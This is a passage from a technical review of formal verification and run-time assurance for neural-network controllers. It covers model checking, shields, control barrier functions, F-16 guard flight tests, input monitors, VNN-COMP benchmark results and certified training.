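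The calculation uses only the polynomial −x and the error of 0.1, not the network itself. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues also replace a trained controller with a polynomial in *Safe DNN-type Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to Newcomb and Ochoa, they build it from Bernstein polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions, and then search for a certificate by sum-of-squares optimisation. This technique proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x.

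The proof applies to the real network only if the error bound holds at every state in the region, not just at sampled ones. Failing to find a certificate is inconclusive, because a more complicated one might exist. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* describes a related method that alternates between training and verification. Its verifier computes the largest set of starting states it can certify, so it produces a safety boundary as well as a yes-or-no answer.

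### Model checking a learned policy

Model checking, an older branch of formal methods, checks every possible run of a system with a finite number of states. Physical systems usually have infinitely many states, so engineers first build an abstract model in which each state stands for a range of real ones. The model checker either confirms that every run satisfies the requirement or returns one that does not. The guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*).

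Learned policies complicate the abstraction because a network may choose different actions in different parts of the same abstract state. A sound model has to include all of these actions, or it may omit a real failure. If it also includes actions the network would never choose in that state, the model checker may report failures that cannot happen.

When the environment involves chance, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state given the action. Once a trained policy has fixed the action in every state, only the transitions are random, and a probabilistic model checker can calculate the exact probability of failure within the model.

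For example, suppose a robot at point A reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to point B. At B, it crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise returns to A. If p and q are the probabilities of an eventual crash from A and B, then

p = 0.1q

q = 0.02 + 0.98p

The solution is p ≈ 0.0022, or about one crash in 450 trips. Tools such as PRISM and Storm solve much larger systems of equations of this kind.

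The number of states grows quickly, especially with several agents. Five robots on a grid of 100 squares have 10 billion possible combinations of positions if they can share squares. If the requirement concerns only which of six zones each robot is in, there are 7,776 combinations. El Mqirmi and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure that generates such a reduced model automatically. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the model is an abstract Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several decision-makers, and the researchers check the agents' joint policies against it. El Mqirmi and colleagues' study is one of two in the review that use formal methods in training.

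Gros and colleagues (2022) simulate the system many times instead of exploring all its states. In their method, deep statistical model checking, the researcher writes the environment as a Markov decision process, and the network selects the action whenever the simulation reaches a choice. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure probability. The method treats the network as a black box, so it can handle networks of any size or type that are fast enough to run many times, but its guarantee is statistical rather than absolute.

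### What clean runs can support

An absolute guarantee covers every run of the model. A statistical guarantee gives an upper limit on the failure rate and a level of confidence that the true rate does not exceed it.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

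(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 10,000 runs produce no failures, an engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most three in 10,000. The claim assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions in use follow the same distribution as in the tests.

A statistical claim about a system can be correct even if the system has a serious fault. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters on the original ACAS Xu networks. For encounters in which the vertical separation changes over time, about seven collisions occurred in 150 million simulations, so a single batch would have contained none about 93 percent of the time. A batch with no collisions supports an upper bound of two in a million on the collision rate. That bound is true for these random encounters,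 but they do not represent real traffic.

The simulations were also misleading about the speeds at which collisions can happen. In the roughly seven simulated collisions, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

### Measuring how close the worst runs come

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives each run a robustness value, the smallest distance from a violation at any point in the run. If a car's closest distance to a wall is 1 metre, the value is 1. A negative value means that the run broke the rule. Unlike a count of failures, this value distinguishes a run that barely avoids a wall from one that stays well clear of it.

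These values vary from run to run because the system involves chance, so Cleaveland and colleagues examine the worst part of the distribution. One measure, the value at risk, corresponds at the 95 percent level to the margin that 95 percent of runs exceed. Another, the conditional value at risk, is the average margin over the worst 5 percent of runs. Because the data are only a sample, the researchers compute a bound on each measure that holds with high confidence.

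Suppose two controllers both complete 1,000 runs without a crash. The first has an average margin of 0.5 metres, but 50 of its runs come within 0.05 metres of a wall. The second averages 0.4 metres and almost never comes closer than 0.3. Both have the same failure count, and the first has the better average, but the second scores better on value at risk.

Cleaveland and colleagues also allow for differences between the model and the real system. If the real car's path always stays within 0.1 metres of the simulated one, the car can get at most 0.1 metres closer to the wall than in simulation, so an engineer can subtract 0.1 metres from the simulated margin. They call the increase in risk caused by such differences the risk verification gap. They calculate limits on this gap for systems whose response to disturbances is mathematically bounded, and estimate it for other systems by comparing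 runs of the model with runs of the real system.

They applied the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through a hallway by lidar and to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. For the underwater vehicle, the "real" system was a detailed physics simulator, and the controllers had been trained on a simpler model. The allowance is useful only if it is smaller than the margin. A car with 0.3 metres to spare in simulation has no guarantee if its real path can differ from the simulated one by 0.4 metres. Estimating the allowance from data also requires runs of the real system in conditions like those it will meet in use.

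## How are safety boundaries enforced while the system runs?

To prove an invariant for a learned controller, a verifier has to show that every action the network chooses keeps the system inside the safe set. If another component can override the network, it is enough that each state in the set has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set, and that the other component finds that action in time.

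In run-time assurance, engineers formally verify a simpler guard instead of the network. The guard checks the network's commands and replaces the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network.

The commands that a guard checks can also come from a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard installed on F-16s less than two years earlier predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

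In a study summarised by Newcomb and Ochoa, Adelt and colleagues (2021) proved that the whole loop is safe whichever action the learning agent picks, provided its contract permits that action. During operation, a monitor checks that the agent's actions satisfy the contract.

### The simplex architecture

In a simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a trusted backup takes over when a monitor finds a problem. One cycle works like this:

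1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the system by the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes control immediately.

If a command passed the third step in the last cycle, the backup can keep the system safe from the current state. The guard therefore always has a safe action available, provided the system started in a state the backup could handle and the predictions are accurate.

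Cofer and colleagues (2022) flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with a guard of this type. Boeing had trained the network by reinforcement learning, as Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary explain in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023). The network produces a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for a conventional autopilot to follow, rather than moving the control surfaces itself. This makes its output easier to check, because the guard can examine a whole route before the aircraft starts to fly it.

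In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the planner avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98 percent of the time. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2 percent failure rate too high for a system working alone and called for an additional safety layer. In most of the failures, however, the other aircraft started so close that even a backup planner probably could not have prevented a conflict.

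In a diagram in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the network and a backup planner each produce a route when the aircraft's detection system raises an alert. The guard predicts the other aircraft's path and the path its own aircraft would take along each route, then assesses whether the two aircraft stay far enough apart. A selector uses the results to choose a route. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the engineers generated the selector's code from a table of safety rules, with a formal proof after each step, and used an SMT solver to analyse the monitor.

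The network needed a guard because, as Cofer reports, a check with the solver Marabou found cases in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an approaching one at the minimum permitted distance. But the guard's assessment depends on its prediction of where the other aircraft will go. Osipychev and colleagues trained the planner against aircraft that never change course, and each route covers 400 seconds, which gives a real pilot plenty of time to turn. If the pilot does turn, the guard has to repeat its assessment while a safe route still exists.

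Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. This works only if the guard and the network don't fail together. If both get another aircraft's position from the same faulty receiver, the guard may approve a route that leads to a collision. Zhang and Li found that no one had studied this kind of failure, known as common cause failure.

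The approach has also been tested for spacecraft inspection. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* used drones in place of spacecraft to test learned controllers with a guard that enforced limits on position and velocity.

 That 2024 study flew the drones in the real world, where the guard had to cope with disturbances that a simulation can leave out.

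### Shields

A simplex guard replaces the network's whole plan. A shield checks one action at a time and often leaves the network several to choose from. Suppose a cart moves along a track towards a wall at 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it can slow down by one, hold its speed or speed up by one, and it then moves that many squares. Engineers can build a shield for it in five steps:

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Here it is G ¬crash, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not".
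2. Build a finite model. Each state combines the number of free squares ahead with the current speed.
3. Mark every state in which all actions cause a crash. These are speed 2 with no free squares, and speed 3 with one or none.
4. Mark every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state, and repeat until no more turn up. This adds speed 3 with two free squares.
5. For each unmarked state, list the actions that lead to another unmarked state.

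The result is a table of permitted actions.

| Free squares ahead | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold | Slow down | Too late | Too late |
| 1 or 2 | Hold, speed up | Slow down, hold | Slow down | Too late |
| 3 to 5 | Hold, speed up | Any | Slow down, hold | Slow down |
| 6 or more | Hold, speed up | Any | Any | Slow down, hold |

During operation, the shield looks up the current state and replaces any action that the table doesn't permit. Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because step 4 would otherwise have marked it. A cart that starts in an unmarked state can therefore never reach the wall at speed, whatever action the network outputs.

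Some rules depend on the past, such as "after a stop signal, do not move until released". Each state in the model must then also record whether the cart is waiting. If another object can move too, an action is safe only if it works for every move that object might make. Both changes enlarge the table, and size is the main limit on this method, as it is in model checking.

Having several agents makes a shield more cautious as well as larger. If two robots on opposite sides of a narrow doorway have separate shields, each shield must allow for the other robot entering first, so both block the doorway and neither robot moves. A joint shield could let one robot through while the other waits. But it has to check combinations of actions, and five robots with five actions each have 3,125 combinations at every step.

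Xiao and colleagues (2023) combine the two arrangements. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, their shields merge when a lack of coordination would block the agents and split again when the agents move apart. Xiao and colleagues build the shields by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and prove that the method guarantees safety. The number of steps matters because, in the cart example, a shield that looked only one step ahead would let the cart reach speed 3 with two free squares left, and the cart would crash two steps later even if it braked as hard as it could.

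### Correcting a network from a table

If engineers have a table of correct answers, they can use it to fix the network's errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply this to simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They train a network to imitate the full table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

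The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries. Together, the network and its small table of corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger correction table.

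Christensen and colleagues' method guarantees correct outputs at every grid point, but not between them. An earlier version by other researchers also covered the space between points, because it used a verifier to compare the network with the table over whole boxes of inputs. In both versions, "correct" means that the system agrees with the original table. Showing that following the table prevents every collision would require a separate closed-loop analysis.

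### Learning behind a guard

A reinforcement-learning agent may try dangerous actions while it learns, so a guard can be useful during training too. Hunt and colleagues (2021) developed Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning for agents that learn from camera images. Newcomb and Ochoa describe how it works:

1. A small object detector, trained on a handful of labelled examples, finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety.
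2. The guard checks the agent's proposed action against a rule about those positions.
3. If the action is unsafe, the guard replaces it with a safe one chosen at random.

Hunt and colleagues proved the rule in differential dynamic logic, which can describe a program and continuous motion together. They also showed that the guard doesn't prevent the agent from learning well. The agent effectively trains in a version of the task with only safe actions, and the best policy there is also the best safe policy in the original task.

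Hunt and colleagues' proof takes the positions of the objects as given, so it does not cover errors in the detector. For the car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, an obstacle 38 metres away is already 2 metres too close. If the detector places that obstacle at 43 metres, the guard calculates 3 metres to spare. If the detector misses the obstacle, the guard does not enforce any distance from it. The guarantee therefore depends on the detector, which is a second learned component.

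### Control barrier functions

A shield's table needs a finite number of states, but a control barrier function uses a formula, which suits continuous motion. The formula gives each state a score h, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and a rule limits how fast the score may fall.

For the braking car, a natural score is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

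Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest possible braking. If the car brakes at a rate u, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, so the score changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v + vu/a

The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −h

with a rate constant of 1 per second in front of h. The closer the score is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Combining the two lines gives the braking that the rule requires:

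u ≥ a(1 − h/v)

Suppose a is 5 metres per second squared, v is 20 metres per second and d is 50 metres. An emergency stop takes 40 metres, so h is 10 metres and the car must brake by at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 metres per second squared. The guard would raise a network command of 1 to 2.5 but would not change a command of 3. At this speed, the rule requires braking only when the obstacle is less than 60 metres away.

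At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the required braking is exactly a. The brakes can deliver this, so the guard always has a safe command available. A poorly chosen score can lack this property. With h = d, the rule would only require v to be no greater than d, so it would accept a speed of 20 metres per second at 20 metres from the obstacle, even though the car needs 40 metres to stop.

The rate constant determines how early the guard acts. In the same situation, the guard requires braking of 3.75 metres per second squared with a constant of 0.5, but none yet with a constant of 2. With a higher constant, the guard interferes less with the network but leaves more of the braking until the end.

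All of this assumes the brakes respond at once. Suppose the car first detects the obstacle at 50 metres and the brakes respond half a second late. The car travels 10 metres during the delay, which uses up the whole margin. The guard then commands full braking, but this command also arrives half a second late. The car has about 2.4 metres less than it needs to stop, and it hits the obstacle at nearly 5 metres per second even though the guard applied its rule correctly throughout.

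Engineers can fix this only if they know about the delay. They include it in the score, which becomes h = d − 0.5v − v²/(2a), and the guard then starts braking 10 metres earlier at this speed.

### Flight tests on an F-16

A similar modelling error appeared in flight when Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a guard based on barrier functions on a modified F-16, with a human pilot giving the commands. As far as they know, it was the first such guard on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

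No short formula gives the room a fighter needs to turn away from a boundary. The guard instead simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The score h is the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. The guard then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how gradually control shifts. Blending replaces the rule on dh/dt, which would require the guard to calculate how the simulated turn changes with every part of the aircraft's state.

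The team made five flights in September 2024 and completed 14 test points. In some, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. In others, the pilot steered towards a virtual fence while the guard turned the aircraft away and kept it flying alongside the fence.

The aircraft exceeded only the g-force limit, by a fraction of a g. The guard enforced this limit more simply than the others, by capping the commanded g-force at 4. In the guard's model, the real g-force approaches the commanded value smoothly and never overshoots, but the actual aircraft responds in a more complicated way and did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

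The guard also had drawbacks for the pilot. It started intervening quite far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A stronger guard would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control. A neural network could be harder to supervise smoothly, since Osipychev and colleagues found that a successful learned policy doesn't necessarily produce smooth commands.

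### Learning the barrier

For many systems, nobody can write a suitable score by hand. Tan and colleagues (2024) take one from reinforcement learning, which often trains a value function to estimate the total future reward from each state. If unsafe states earn less reward, the value function already ranks states partly by safety. Newcomb and Ochoa report that Tan's team converts it into a barrier function and then verifies that every state with a safe score has an action that keeps the score safe.

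The verification step is essential because an estimation error could make a doomed state look safe. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until it crashes, and each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Staying safe forever is worth 10 points and crashing after 30 steps is worth about 9.6, so an error of half a point could be enough to mistake one for the other. Tan and colleagues' experiments indicate that valid barriers can be learned this way. Once verified, the function can serve as a guard or as a safety certificate for the policy.

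### Monitoring inputs and activations

The guards described so far check physical quantities, such as distance and speed, against a rule. The output of a network that finds a runway in an image is harder to check, because the guard would need the runway's correct location. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 studies, that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the input data.

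Unusual activity inside the network is one warning sign. A basic monitor records the values of selected neurons for every training input and stores a set that contains them all. It raises a warning when a new input produces values outside this set. If one neuron's values range from 1 to 3 in training, a harmless change to a familiar image might push the value to 3.2 and cause a false alarm.

Cheng (2021) reduces such alarms by using formal reasoning to build the set. If small changes to the training images can move the neuron's value by at most 0.4, the monitor can store the range from 0.6 to 3.4. A warning then proves that the new image is not close to any training image. However, an unfamiliar image might produce a value inside the range, such as 2, and raise no warning. The network can also be wrong about a familiar image.

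Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three kinds according to the problem each one detects:

- **Design-domain monitors** check whether the system is operating under its intended conditions. They usually apply fixed rules to sensor data, so engineers can verify them.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** check whether an input differs from the training data, without using the network.
- **Model-scope monitors** look for signs that this particular network is making an error, using its internal values or its output.

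They tested three checks, one of each type, on the runway-finding network. The first checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The second measured four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared values near the network's output with those from correct detections in training.

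The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the runway's outline too inaccurately. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of errors among the images that the monitors accepted.

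| Monitors | Wrong images caught | Wrong images missed | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that the three kinds mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 82 errors, compared with 97 for the monitors, and results on the remaining images were only slightly more reliable than without monitoring. The model-scope monitor alone achieved most of this improvement while rejecting about a fifth as many good images.

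These figures slightly understate how well the design-domain monitor works. It is meant to reject images taken outside the intended conditions, even when the network reads them correctly, but the table counts those correctly read images as good images lost.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors because it rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught about 6 percent of them. It depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disrupts. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the two monitors together missed about 70 percent of the errors.

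### Missed hazards and false alarms

A monitor that rejects everything would look perfect if engineers counted only missed hazards. They also need to know how many good outputs a monitor rejects and what the system does after a rejection. If the aircraft can use the next image a moment later, one false alarm does little harm, but a long run of them could force the pilot to abandon the landing. Dario and colleagues judge images one at a time, so their results don't show how often such runs would occur.

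As a network improves, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false. Suppose a network makes one error in 10,000 images, and a monitor catches 99 percent of errors while rejecting only 1 percent of good images. In a million images, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 errors but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so around 99 percent of its alarms are false. That monitor would be far better than any of the three tested on the runway images. Dario and colleagues consider the combined availability of those three too low for safety-critical use.

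## How large and how realistic are the systems that have been verified?

The most common finding in the reviews is that verification works only on small and medium-sized networks. Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition, can be used to test this because the organisers also publish the size of each network. In 2026, the largest network had 138 million parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for that network, but failed to settle 77 of 200 properties of two networks with only about 70,000 parameters each.

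### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Each VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark are supposed to total no more than six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most developers choose a machine with one GPU. Benchmarks that at least half of the developers vote for form the regular track, and the others form an extended track.

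Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, came first and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of those problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose two networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. Without safeNLP, the winner solved 2,084 of 2,293 problems, or 91 percent.

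These percentages don't measure how much the tools improved in a year, because the regular track gained several hard benchmarks and even benchmarks with the same name had a different mix of true and false properties. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding fixed benchmarks designed to track progress.

Many of the competition problems are easy, including some on fairly large networks. SuperSimple, a new entry that one of the organisers submitted as a baseline, runs a quick search for counterexamples and then computes CROWN bounds without any splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46 percent. On a benchmark of malware detectors with up to 1.5 million parameters, it solved 149 of 150.

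The other entry, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 problems solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them, Stanley Bak, had already developed the verifier nnenum, so the team was experienced, but the result still suggests that writing a competitive verifier takes much less work than it used to.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

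The table lists α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on twelve benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
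| Binarised road-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Collins Aerospace (extended track) | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor robot vision | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Networks for computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 194 |
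| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

There is little sign that larger networks are harder to verify. Only two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, proved any of the 68 true properties of the smallest network in the table. PyRAT proved none of them, but it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, a network about 500,000 times larger.

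The difficulty of verification depends partly on the size of the input region. VGGNet16 classifies photographs, and its properties range from a change to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. If only one input value can change, the region is a short line along which most of the network's ReLUs never switch between active and inactive, so the verifier has few separate cases to check. The drone properties cover whole rings of states around the point where the drone should settle. In each ring, the verifier must prove that an energy-like score keeps falling under the controller's commands.

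The input region that a benchmark covers can be very small. MetaRoom, for example, tests whether a robot's vision network still recognises an object after the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a moving robot's camera would shake by far more than these amounts.

The number of inputs matters too, because a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes when there are few inputs. Splitting each input into 100 steps produces 10,000 boxes for two inputs, 10 billion for five, and 10⁶¹⁴⁴ for the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 problems. Most of those parameters are also zeros that the proposers introduced when they rearranged the networks into a standard form.

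At the other extreme, the Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs. The tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, which shows that they can find faults in a network with that many inputs, but not that they can prove one safe.

### How close the benchmarks are to real systems

People who propose benchmarks often simplify a system so that verification tools can handle it. For a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, they replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark covers networks that help a database find records. The original design chains several networks, and the output of one determines which runs next. Verifiers handle such switches badly, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job.

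The aircraft-equipment monitor from Collins Aerospace may be the benchmark closest to industrial use. Its three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, use recent sensor readings to estimate how much longer a component will last. Some properties let 2 to 16 readings change by between 5 and 40 percent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026. Tools can therefore check networks of this size, at least when the properties concern a limited number of readings.

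Ranges of pixel values describe real scenes poorly, so one benchmark for camera-based systems, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, adds a second network that generates the images. The second network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces a picture that the camera might see. The steering network takes that picture as input. The verifier treats the two as one network with four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems.

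A proof of this kind covers every picture that the drawing network can produce within the chosen ranges. It applies to the real aircraft only if those pictures include what the camera will record. For example, the proof doesn't cover wet taxiways if the network can't draw them.

### Spreading the calculation over several GPUs

Larger networks also need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing a verifier's work between two GPUs.

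The first, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds. For a network with 262,144 neurons in its hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But tight bounds for neurons in the middle of a split section would require constant communication between the GPUs, so the program uses plain intervals there instead. In tests on digit-reading networks, this made almost no difference to the final bounds with two layers, but moved them by up to about 6 with four layers and up to about 790 with six. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything. All three networks had layers of the same width, so the experiment also shows why depth can matter more than size.

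The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores the weights in pieces and assembles one layer at a time. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons each, and the verifier keeps C matrices of bound coefficients in memory at once. The main memory requirements are roughly:

one GPU: (d + C) × h²

P GPUs: (d/P + 1 + C) × h² on each

Adding GPUs shrinks only the term d/P. With four layers and C = 1, two GPUs reduce the peak from 5h² to 4h², and no number of GPUs can reduce it below 2h². Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured savings of 34 to 39 percent, more than this formula predicts, partly because the single-GPU program had other overheads.

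They also used the second method to complete a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. That network has fewer than 4 million parameters and already fits on one GPU, so the proof shows that the method works but not that it extends verification to larger networks. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron took up most of the memory, so splitting up the weights does not remove the main bottleneck.

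### More kinds of network and property

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extend the NNV tool to video, three-dimensional scans and networks that work on graphs, such as a map of a power grid. They present their experiments as demonstrations that the methods work, not as tests of scale. In the video experiment, the network classifies four-frame clips of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved that the classification was robust for 7 of 10 clips and was inconclusive for the other three.

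NNV3 can also allow for errors in a network's weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, for example, can shift each one by about 0.2 percent of its layer's range. With errors of that size in one layer of a digit-reading network, NNV3 proved that the network's answer could not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The computation needed rises quickly if the weights can vary in several layers or in a wide layer.

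NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee for networks too large for a proof. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and builds a set of outputs from the results. Tumlin and colleagues applied this to three properties of the simplified YOLO detector, with 9,230 samples for each. With 99.9 percent confidence, the set contains the output for at least 99.9 percent of inputs drawn in the same way. A violation could still lie in the remaining 0.1 percent, and an attacker would not choose inputs at random. However, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the detector's 72 competition properties in 2026, so full proofs are often possible for this network.

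### Training a network so that it can be verified

Newcomb and Ochoa found that researchers in their sample rarely apply formal methods during training. This finding does not describe the field as a whole, because since at least 2018 researchers have used certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in training.

Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training adds a second loss, calculated from the worst output that the bounds allow when the input changes by up to ε. One current method, MTL-IBP, combines two estimates of the worst case:

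loss = (1 − κ) × loss on an attacked image + κ × loss on the interval bound

The first estimate is usually too low because it comes from a quick search for a harmful change, which may miss the worst one. The second is usually too high, and the constant κ sets the balance between them. Intervals suit this purpose because they take little compute, and the computer has to recalculate them at every training step.

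The effect on verification can be large even when the network's behaviour stays the same. Take these two networks, with x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 1

y = ReLU(10x + 10) − ReLU(9x + 9) − 1

Both return x exactly. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds the first between −1 and 1, but it bounds the second between −19 and 19. Ordinary training does not favour either one, while certified training favours the first because its worst-case loss is lower.

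The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six state-of-the-art image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. The "certified" column gives the share of 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that no permitted change alters the answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided |
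|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories. Networks trained without any guarantee routinely classify more than 95 percent of them correctly, but networks with a guarantee against changes of 8 steps misclassify more than 40 percent of unaltered images, which makes them too inaccurate to use for detecting obstacles.

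Some of the gap comes from the verifier rather than the network. For changes of 2 steps, the verifier proved 60 percent of images robust for the wide network and 66 percent for the standard one. If every undecided image were also robust, those figures would rise to 74.6 and 72.6 percent, so a faster verifier might show that the wide network is more robust.

Certified training also applies to controllers. In the drone benchmark, the controller and its energy-like score were trained together in this way. Training on whole sets of states follows the same idea, and it made one of the navigation controllers much faster to verify.

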